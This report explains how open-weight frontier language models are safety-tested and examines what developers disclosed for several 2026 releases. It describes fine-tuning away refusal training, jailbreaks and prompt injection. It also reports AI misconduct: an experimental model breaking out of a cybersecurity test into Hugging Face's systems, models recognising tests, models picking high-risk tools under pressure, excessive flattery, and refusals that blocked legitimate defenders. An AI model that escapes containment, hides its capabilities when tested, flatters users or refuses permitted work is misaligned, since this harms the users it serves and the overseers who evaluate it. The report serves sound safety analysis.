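# Safety evaluations and red-teaming of open-weight frontier language models

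## How open weights change safety testing

A trained large language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own or a partner's computers, and outsiders can only send the model requests through an app or an API (a channel for requests from other programs). Testers designed many of their methods for closed models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns against applying those methods unchanged to open models, because the tester of an open model has to consider every version that other people might later make of it.

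Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on private machines without the developer receiving any record of its use. They can also fine-tune it, which means further training it on chosen examples to add a skill or remove a behavior, and share the altered copy with anyone. Hardware is less of an obstacle than the size of these models suggests. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, but two Apple desktop computers can hold all of it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Fine-tuning a model that large takes far more computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. But a single such group can make its version available to everyone by putting it online.

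Licences add legal conditions. Z.ai's licence for its model GLM-5.3 permits private use, fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Such a clause can influence a large cloud company but does little to stop a criminal who has a copy of the model.

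People often call these models open source, which Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes as imprecise shorthand. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it. Most open-weight developers keep their training data and training code private, so outsiders can run and alter the finished model but cannot reconstruct how it was made. Some developers share more. Reflection AI published recipes for the later stages of training along with the weights of its model Beam, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. The missing data matters to testers. Some developers have looked into filtering harmful material out of their training data, but the public knows little about their methods or how well they work, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*,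 an overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

The main open-weight models at the end of 2026 come from China and the United States. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and Reflection AI released Beam a day later (Marshall, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, 2026). Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October and had released its weights by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December (Amazon, 2026).

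### Which protections survive publication

A company that runs a closed model can protect it through training and through safeguards on the company's own computers. Once the weights are released, users can run the model without those external safeguards. The protections built in by training remain in every copy, though users can undo some of them.

| Protection | In a closed service | Once the weights are public |
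|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer can verify customers and ban abusers | Copies circulate without any account |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | Private use is invisible; a company that hosts the model can still watch its own customers |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can run them on every exchange | The developer can publish filters too, but users can switch them off |
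| Refusal training | Users can only try to talk the model round | It travels with the weights, and fine-tuning can remove it |
| Hazardous material left out of training | The model lacks the knowledge | The gap remains until someone supplies the material |
| Withdrawal | The developer can shut the model down or restore an older version | The developer can stop its own downloads; existing copies keep working |
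| Later fixes | Every user gets them at once | Only users who choose the new version get them |

Two OpenAI releases show why it matters whether a developer can withdraw a model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. Halting downloads can still slow the spread of a bad model, as AISI points out.

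The difference between open-weight models and closed services is less sharp than the table suggests. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through the API, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections that way. However, the developer of a closed model can block this method after learning about it.

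Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so a careful developer concentrates its effort before release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published them two weeks later, after additional safety evaluation. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example of staged release, in which vetted security partners tried the model first. Z.ai staff contributed to their framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. Moonshot AI also started with a service, but on launch day it promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. Committing publicly to a date leaves a developer less room to act on anything discovered before then.

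Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also cut hacking data before releasing the weights. In principle, this is one of the stronger protections, because fine-tuning cannot restore a skill the model never learned. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, and cutting hacking data from that training would not by itself remove hacking skills K3 had already learned.

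### Ability and refusal are separate measurements

A capability evaluation measures the best a model can do on a task, while a safeguard evaluation measures whether the model, or the system around it, refuses harmful requests. For a closed service the two results combine fairly naturally, since the public can use the model only with its safeguards on. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the safeguard result may not apply to the model they run.

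Suppose testers ask two models, a thousand times each, for a program that would break into a hospital's network. The first model can write the program but always refuses, while the second always agrees but writes programs that never work. A safeguard evaluation gives the first model a perfect score and the second a zero. Both developers then publish their weights, and someone fine-tunes the first model until it stops refusing, which makes its hacking skill available to anyone with a copy. The second model's programs still fail, so its marginal risk (the risk it adds beyond what an attacker could already do) is small.

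The example assumes that removing refusals is easier than adding skills, and the published evidence mostly supports that. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on trillions of words or word fragments. Refusal usually comes from a much shorter phase at the end. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for less than $200 of computing, and others who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. Still, the second model in the example is safe only as long as nobody trains it in the skills it lacks, and a capability evaluation of the released model cannot determine whether someone could do so.

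Safeguard evaluations are still useful for open models. Many people will use an open model unmodified, often through a hosting company, so its refusals will still apply to them. Those refusals prevent accidents and deter attackers who lack the skill to alter the model. But a high refusal rate doesn't measure the worst that the weights make possible. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, for instance, reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". That result describes the model as Meta trained it, and assessing altered copies requires a different test.

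### Elicitation

A low score on a capability evaluation can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to draw out its full ability. Testers call this work elicitation, and it includes better instructions, more computing time, further training, and software tools that let the model run code or search files. The software around a model, called its harness, can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts by itself. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, sees much of the danger in the harness.

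A model can score higher when it has more time, even if its weights stay the same. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 105 with a two-hour limit and 130 with six hours, according to Z.ai's own figures, which KIberblick reproduced. Further training can also raise scores. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, and the score on the company's own benchmark of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Few people who download a model have Moonshot's computing power, so this is an extreme example of what a user might do. But it fits a wider pattern that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

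A safety test measures the score a model reaches with one team's effort to elicit its capabilities. The danger of a published model depends on the highest score that anyone's efforts will reach for as long as copies exist, and the test shows only that this maximum is at least as high as the team's score. The developer of a closed model has a milder version of this problem because it decides which tools and kinds of fine-tuning to offer, and it can retest the model and tighten its safeguards when a better harness appears. The developer of an open model has to make a single judgement before release that accounts for tools that do not exist yet.

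Researchers broadly agree that safety tests of open models should include tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model must examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, and UK AISI recommends audits with full access to the weights, so that testers can alter the model as an attacker would. Tse and colleagues go further and describe simulated tampering as a way to obtain "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour. This seems to overstate what tampering can show, because a team that fails to make a model harmful learns only what its own effort can achieve, and a better-equipped team may later succeed. Tampering tests bring the estimate closer to the maximum harm, but like any other test, they give only a lower bound.

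Published tests often stop well short of drawing out a model's full abilities. UK AISI measured the hacking ability of several open models in 2026, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the results probably understate the models' maximum ability slightly, because the testers did not tailor their elicitation to those models. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release, perhaps even with more thorough testing.

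GLM-5.3 shows why the timing of safety tests matters. On 29 October, two months after the model's weights came out, the research group Epoch AI published a report, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, on attacks built from security fixes for the Firefox browser. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Z.ai could no longer change the copies that people had downloaded, whether or not its testers had foreseen such attacks.

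### The case for publishing

The features that make open weights hard to control also make them useful, including for safety research. Some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and UK AISI uses open weights in its own research on model transparency. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims against a copy that the developer cannot quietly change. Foerster told Hall that some closed providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

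A hospital or ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sends no data to the provider, and it can adapt the model to a language or task that a large company has no reason to serve. Amazon says it opened Ergo partly because customers want this kind of control. Open release also lowers the cost of entering the market and gives buyers more choice. In *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) present Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that will not or cannot use Chinese models.

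Strict refusals can block defenders as well as attackers, because their requests can look just alike. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish their weights. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A safeguard evaluation does not measure this problem unless it also includes legitimate requests. Closed developers could reduce the problem by exempting vetted defenders, though a defender in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

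Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues more broadly in Hall's article that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious actors elsewhere, because capable open models are already available, and would leave the most powerful systems with a few companies. This argument is strong for a model that only matches what people can already download, but weaker for a more capable one, because open models still trail the best closed ones by some months and UK AISI regards that delay as time for defenders to prepare.

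In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act as they improved. According to Tse and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. Under both positions, the decision depends on evidence about particular models, so safety tests matter a good deal.

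## Who writes the threat models, thresholds and benchmarks

A safety test starts from a threat model, a statement of who might cause which harm, with what skills and resources, and how an AI model would help. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer promises extra protection or holds a model back. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures how close a model comes to that level. Developers write most of the thresholds, but many of the benchmarks come from academics and governments, so a score often measures something slightly different from what the threshold describes.

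### Developers' thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon but no Chinese developers. METR compiled the list before Meta revised its policy in April 2026, so newer policies may be missing. The nearest Chinese equivalents seem to be guides for the whole field. Shanghai AI Laboratory published one with Concordia AI in 2025, and Z.ai staff contributed to the 2026 guide by Tse and colleagues. These guides describe good practice but don't commit a particular company to hold back a particular kind of model.

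OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out adequate protections. Meta tested Muse Spark Open under what it calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and reports that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, gives detailed thresholds, though Meta may have changed them before the October release. Amazon sets a single Critical threshold for each kind of risk. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* explains that a model that crosses this threshold cannot be deployed until Amazon has suitable safeguards.

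| | OpenAI: High | Meta: High | Amazon: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws | The model "could substantially contribute" to, for example, a ruinous break-in at an organisation with typical security, or the discovery of flaws that would take expert teams a month or more | The model would let a moderately skilled attacker find new, valuable flaws and automate attacks on them |
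| Biological and chemical weapons | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets people with basic technical training create known threats | The model "could substantially contribute" to, for example, small groups of limited skill succeeding at "complex chemical or biological workflows" | The model would "enable a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon |
| Point of comparison | For biology and chemistry, the tools of 2021 | For hacking, what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities" | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
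| If the weights will be public | Same threshold, but testers fine-tune the model first | Same threshold, but testers first train the model in the relevant skills | The thresholds make no distinction |

OpenAI also lists the release of weights among the changes that can warrant reassessing a model. Releasing weights makes a larger difference once a model is rated High. OpenAI names three ways to argue that malicious users cannot do severe harm with a High model: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches abuse in time, or only trusted people get access. The last two need a hosted service, and fine-tuning can remove refusals. So although the written threshold is the same for open and closed models, a High rating nearly rules out open release unless someone develops protections that survive modification.

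In Meta's hacking evaluations, a model stays in the lowest risk group if it scores below 75% in every category of simple challenges, with ten attempts at each. This test is sensitive because ten attempts let a model reach about 75% with a constant 13% chance of success on each one (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). A model that reaches 75% in any category counts as High risk until Meta has tested it on harder tasks. It keeps that rating if, for example, it can get through a realistic company network at least once in ten attempts without setting off standard alarms.

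OpenAI describes its High level for hacking only in words, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the wording vague. The commentator also worries that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers well before it automates their work, which a threshold based on automation would miss. The commentary considers misuse a fairly low-stakes problem for models that a company can withdraw, because small incidents would probably come before large ones, but this reasoning does not apply to open-weight models, which cannot be withdrawn once released.

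The frameworks resemble each other partly because large American developers share their methods through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that the main domains are weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the companies' biology thresholds as "slight variations on the same core" idea, which is that a model gives people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other available resources do.

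Each company also decides whether its own model has crossed its thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the leadership decides, while at Meta the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who tested Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite against Amazon's thresholds, work for Amazon. These ratings do not always support release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model.

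### Governments, academics and child-protection groups

Two government institutes have tested Chinese open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received its present name and remit in June 2025. It arranges voluntary tests with companies, concentrating on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models. UK AISI took its present name in February 2025, when the British government turned its focus towards security and crime. Its remit covers weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institutes do not have to use any developer's threshold in their reports. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Moonshot AI's model with others and names no level at which publishing the weights would be too dangerous.

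The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon do not include harmful manipulation in their catastrophic-risk thresholds. Companies that sign the Code still define their own risk levels within each domain. Releasing a frontier model's weights does not take its developer out of this system, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

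Academics and testing firms mostly contribute benchmarks. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, presented CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on real software, and said that the American and British institutes, OpenAI and Anthropic had also received it. Developers can also shape the work of outside testers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document in which OpenAI lists four areas for assessment. Companies would get time to fix problems before assessors publish, and could request redactions. This delay protects users of a closed model while the company repairs it, but if the weights are already public, the delay is useful mainly for warning people.

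Child-protection organisations work largely outside these frameworks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which leaves out the sexual abuse of a child. Meta tests for child safety under separate, long-standing policies, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In 2024, the American nonprofit Thorn helped write child-safety principles that several large developers agreed to follow. The law and the experience of such groups, rather than a capability threshold, determine what developers test for in child safety.

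### How ExploitBench turns a threat model into a score

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) introduced a benchmark that CAISI and UK AISI later used on Kimi K3. Lee and Brumley both work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at the security company Bugcrowd. Their threat model is an attacker who studies a published security fix and builds an attack on people who have not installed it yet. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported were similar. The benchmark's target is V8, the part of Chrome and several other browsers that runs programs embedded in web pages.

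The benchmark has 41 tasks, each built around one real flaw from 2024 or later. The model receives V8's source code and a short description of the flaw and the fix, but no working attack. It can run programs, search files and submit attempts for grading. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They chose to limit turns because a time limit penalises models on slow servers and a cost limit penalises expensive ones. ExploitGym, a benchmark with 898 tasks, uses a time limit, and the type of limit alone can change how two models compare.

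Models are graded on a sequence of 16 steps, called flags. A model earns two for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the flaw, four for gaining limited control inside V8's protective barrier, five for getting past the barrier and two for taking over the program. The grading software checks each step on an untouched copy of V8 with freshly randomised values, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming success. Epoch AI plots the average share of flags that a model earns. A model that triggers every flaw but gets no further scores 5/16, or 31%, without producing a usable attack, so readers need to know which steps a model reached as well as its overall score.

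ExploitBench covers only part of what the developers' thresholds describe. OpenAI's High level includes automating the discovery of flaws, whereas every ExploitBench task supplies the flaw. Lee and Brumley also leave out the later steps of an attack, such as evading security software and making the attack work on machines that differ from the test copy. They warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful real-world attacks. A high score shows only that a model can manage one difficult stage, but a low score is still informative because a model that fails when given the flaw and its fix is unlikely to do better without them.

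Anyone can see the tasks, because Lee and Brumley published the code and test environments, along with transcripts for the publicly available models. *Independent ExploitBench Results* is an unofficial collection of runs by outsiders. A full run takes 123 attempts, three for each flaw. At the average costs Lee and Brumley report, a run costs about $670 for Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model, and about $25,000 for Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model. Most outsiders could not repeat the Mythos test even if they could pay for it, because Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley access under a collaboration agreement. A university can repeat the test on exactly the same version of an open-weight model years later.

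Two academics' choices can strongly influence a government evaluation. CAISI and UK AISI usually estimate a model's overall hacking ability from several benchmarks, but for Kimi K3 they used only ExploitBench, which the two academics created. The agencies acknowledged that relying on one benchmark made the estimate less certain.

### Three questions about a release

A developer considering release can ask whether the model is dangerous in absolute terms, whether it adds to what existing models already allow, and whether it refuses harmful requests. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assessed absolute danger in both the model as trained and a version that its own staff had fine-tuned as an attacker might. It then asked whether release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) answers no each time and covers refusals separately.

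A model can seem safe by one measure and less safe by another. Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on such tests. Its release therefore made a more capable hacking model available to download. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

K3's absolute risk is harder to judge. K3 got through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which resembles Meta's example of High risk. The result would not meet Meta's test, however, because that example requires the model to avoid standard alarms and this network had none. It could still worry a government considering small organisations with weak security.

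A new model that matched an existing one in helping novices make a known biological weapon would be dangerous in absolute terms but add little marginal risk. Even if it refused every harmful request, neither assessment would change once its weights were public. A claim that a model "passed" its safety tests means little unless the developer specifies whether the tests measured absolute danger, marginal risk or refusals.

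### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

A release's marginal risk depends on the baseline, or what counts as already available. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, so years of progress in AI do not make a new model look safer. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models used a moving baseline. The European Code also uses a moving baseline, because it exempts a model from its security measures for weights if a more capable model is already available for download.

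An open-weight model's marginal risk is more fairly measured against what an attacker can actually use, including other open models and whatever help people can still get from closed ones. CAISI and UK AISI switched off the outer safeguards of American closed models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An attacker may get more practical help from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one that does, so comparing an open-weight model with closed frontier models at full strength can understate its marginal risk.

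The main objection to a moving baseline is that it can keep rising. Suppose a rule allows each release to be at most 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available. If ten successive releases each use the full 5%, the danger grows by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Every developer has followed the rule, but nobody has decided that a 63% increase is acceptable. A fixed limit of 20% above the starting point would have stopped the fourth release, since 1.05^4 is about 1.22.

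Defenders of marginal risk reply that people could still download the other nine models if the tenth were held back, so withholding it would hurt legitimate users and barely slow an attacker. That is right about the tenth decision taken alone, but it is much less convincing as a policy for all ten, because each developer can use earlier releases to excuse its own. OpenAI argues in a plan for cybersecurity that AI with advanced hacking skills will almost certainly spread around the world, partly because open alternatives keep improving. Even if that is true, how fast it spreads still depends on what developers choose to release.

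Another reply is that ability and harm can grow at different rates. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so models that are 63% better at hacking need not cause 63% more damage. This argument is strongest for software whose owners install fixes quickly. It is weaker for old hospital equipment, and weaker still for biological weapons, because a society cannot vaccinate people the way it updates software.

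A fixed baseline becomes less useful as ordinary tools improve. Eventually almost any useful model will offer more than the tools of 2021 did, and the threshold will no longer separate risky releases from harmless ones. OpenAI keeps its biological threshold fixed but may lower the safeguards it requires in one situation, when another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards and so raises the risk that everyone already faces. OpenAI may do this only if the change adds no meaningful risk, it announces the change publicly, and it remains more protective than the other developer. The last condition slows a race to the bottom but does not prevent one, since a company can keep weakening its safeguards as competitors weaken theirs, provided its own stay slightly stronger.

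The most defensible rule combines the two approaches by requiring that a release add little to what attackers can already use and stay below a fixed ceiling. OpenAI assessed gpt-oss's biological risk in roughly this way. The ceiling will sometimes block a model that adds almost nothing, but without it, small increases from successive releases could add up without limit.

### Public and private benchmarks

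Anyone can inspect a public benchmark, find mistakes in it and check a developer's score, but its tasks can end up in a model's training data. The software flaws used in ExploitBench are public, and people have written about how to exploit them. Randomised grading blocks the crudest form of memorisation. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed memory addresses written into them, and none earned credit for it. The grading does not stop a model from remembering a general technique, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. They also expect developers to use benchmarks like theirs as training exercises, which would make the scores harder to interpret and could make the models better at hacking.

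A model trained on leaked solutions to a hacking benchmark looks more dangerous than it is, which may delay its release but does the public little harm. Secrecy matters more for refusal tests, because a model trained on the exact test requests looks safer than it is. It also matters for biology tests, where a detailed set of questions and answers could itself help someone build a weapon.

Private benchmarks avoid these problems but require trust. Meta keeps some of its safety tests away from the teams that train its models, and it does not publish the full steps of its threat scenarios. Both precautions are sensible, but they leave outsiders unable to tell whether the tasks were too easy, whether the grading was fair or whether the scenarios left out an obvious route to harm. A private benchmark is more credible when the model's developer does not own it, and more credible still when several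 independent testers run it and get similar results.

Open weights let an institute keep its test tasks secret by running them on its own machines. To test a closed model, it usually has to send the tasks to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. CAISI and UK AISI could not run Kimi K3 on their own machines because they tested it in the days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They ran only some of their hacking tests, citing the way the model was hosted.

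## What developers report when they release weights

Developers usually publish a model card with the weights, describing the model's design, tests and limits. Some add a longer safety report. These documents are better evidence of what a company chose to measure and disclose than of how dangerous the model is, because the company picks the tests, decides how much effort to put into eliciting dangerous capabilities, and can leave out results it dislikes.

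Developers differ widely in how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how companies documented their tests for dangerous abilities. On biological and chemical risk, some companies gave scores with human and AI baselines and stated how the model rated under their safety frameworks. Another reported that experts had designed evaluations and done red-teaming, but gave no numbers or details. Readers need scores and baselines to check whether a company's conclusion follows from its tests.

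A developer may have run a test without reporting the result. It may still be writing up the work, or it may be withholding a biology result because the details could help someone build a weapon. Readers can infer something from a missing result only to the extent that the developer would have published a good one. A developer's unflattering admissions deserve more trust than its assurances, because it had a reason to leave the admissions out.

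### Meta's reports on its closed models

Meta published a good deal about the closed versions of Muse Spark before it released any weights. It tested the first version, from April 2026, before and after adding safeguards. The tests covered hacking, chemical and biological threats, violence, child safety and crime. Meta also promised that its safety reports would explain its risk assessments, its reasons for deploying a model and where its evaluations fell short.

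In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta says it found elevated risks before it applied mitigations. It also found that the model was susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps adjusting a request until the model complies, and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads during a task. However, Muse Spark complied with fewer requests for help with hacking than any comparable model Meta tested.

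The model also refused 98% of requests on one benchmark related to biological weapons, according to Fortune (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without the number of requests. Refusing 49 out of 50 requests is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%, while refusing 980 out of 1,000 narrows the range to between about 97% and 99%.

A given refusal rate offers less protection once the weights are public, because someone with a private copy can keep trying unnoticed. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, a hundred attempts would produce at least one answer about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time. An answer may also be useless. Still, a developer that plans to release weights should report how often the model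 still refuses when testers rephrase and repeat their requests.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, contributed to Meta's tests by testing Muse Spark itself. It found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so Meta's low measured rates of deception are somewhat less reassuring.

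The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes the university's benchmark, which has 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 tools covering hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). Each scenario puts the model under pressure, such as limited resources, to see whether it will choose a high-risk tool. Muse Spark was less inclined to do so than other leading models. Many models chose such tools even when they lacked the skill to use them, so testing capability alone would not have revealed the problem. For an open-weight model, however, a good score would be reassuring only about unaltered copies.

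Using an outside benchmark is a weaker check than having outsiders run the tests, because the developer may still choose the settings, run the model and decide which scores to publish. A developer that credits an outside organisation in a model card should therefore explain what that organisation did.

The next version raised more concern. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, Meta acknowledged that, without mitigations, it could not rule out that the model had reached the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons or for hacking. This is weaker than a finding that the model was dangerous, but it means Meta was relying on protections around the closed model one version before Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it later released.

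### The release of Muse Spark Open

In August 2026, Meta said it would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which is Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training. Meta wanted the training to make the model resist misuse "without system guardrails", according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team.

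This prepares the model for users who run it without Meta's filters, but not necessarily for those who fine-tune it. On the same day, PyTorch announced that its training software already supported fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, so Meta expected users to modify the model.

Meta's launch post contains much less about safety than its reports on the closed model.

| | Closed Muse Spark (reports and announcements) | Muse Spark Open (launch post only) |
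|---|---|---|
| Hacking, chemical and biological risks | Meta tested for all of them, before and after adding protections | Meta says it evaluated "the most severe risks" but does not list them |
| Child safety | Meta tested against its long-standing policies | No specific mention |
| Fine-tuned version | Outsiders had no weights to alter | No mention |
| Outside testers | Apollo Research | No mention |
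| Safety figures | Include a 98% refusal rate on one benchmark | None; Meta refers readers to the model card |

Meta put its detailed results in the model card, so the gaps in the last column do not show that it skipped these tests. It also promised a full evaluation report "soon" but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, although it could have done so without attracting attention. Meta did not explain in its launch post why it released the weights before the report.

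If outside experts read the late report and spot a serious weakness in the model, they can warn users and hosting companies, but Meta can fix it only in future releases.

### How the open model could have met Meta's thresholds

Meta says Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in its framework, but does not explain how in the launch post. A model could meet them because it lacks a dangerous ability or because its protections reduce the risk enough. Only the first reason is likely to hold up well after fine-tuning.

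Meta may have tested the new model more thoroughly and ruled out the abilities it had been unsure about in Muse Spark 1.1. This is plausible for hacking. When Amazon compared its model Ergo with twelve others, Muse Spark Open scored only 5.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete tasks through a computer's command line. GLM-5.3 scored 36.9% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 63.3%. Amazon ran these tests itself and had an interest in Ergo looking good, so it may not have tried as hard to get high scores from a competitor's model. But Muse Spark Open also trailed both Chinese models on AutomationBench-AA, whose scores came from an independent leaderboard.

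General skill with computers overlaps considerably with hacking ability, though the two are not the same. GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August, so Muse Spark Open probably added little to what attackers could already do with open models.

The scores are much less informative about chemical and biological risk. None of the twelve benchmarks in Amazon's comparison tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and a model that is poor at operating a computer can still contain a lot of biological knowledge. Additional safety training usually teaches a model to withhold such knowledge without reliably erasing it. If Muse Spark Open met the chemical and biological threshold because it refuses requests, the result may not hold for altered copies.

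Meta may have dealt with this. Its April framework requires testers to train an open-weight candidate in the relevant skills before rating it. However, the company says it followed its current framework, which has a different name and may have different rules. OpenAI had already reported a similar test in its gpt-oss model card in August 2025. A comparable account from Meta would be more useful than another refusal rate, especially if it included how much training the testers did and how far the model's scores rose.

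Meta could also compare Muse Spark Open with the closed Muse Spark 1.3, which has the same base model and differs mainly in its later training. Dangerous-capability results for 1.3 would give some idea of what a well-funded group could get out of the open version with more training, though they would not set an upper limit.

Meta limited the April version of its framework to chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. If the current version has the same scope, meeting the thresholds would not be evidence of child safety. Meta also stated that the model showed strong safeguards in the "risk categories measured". Those categories may include child safety, but the launch post doesn't specify them.

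### Other recent releases

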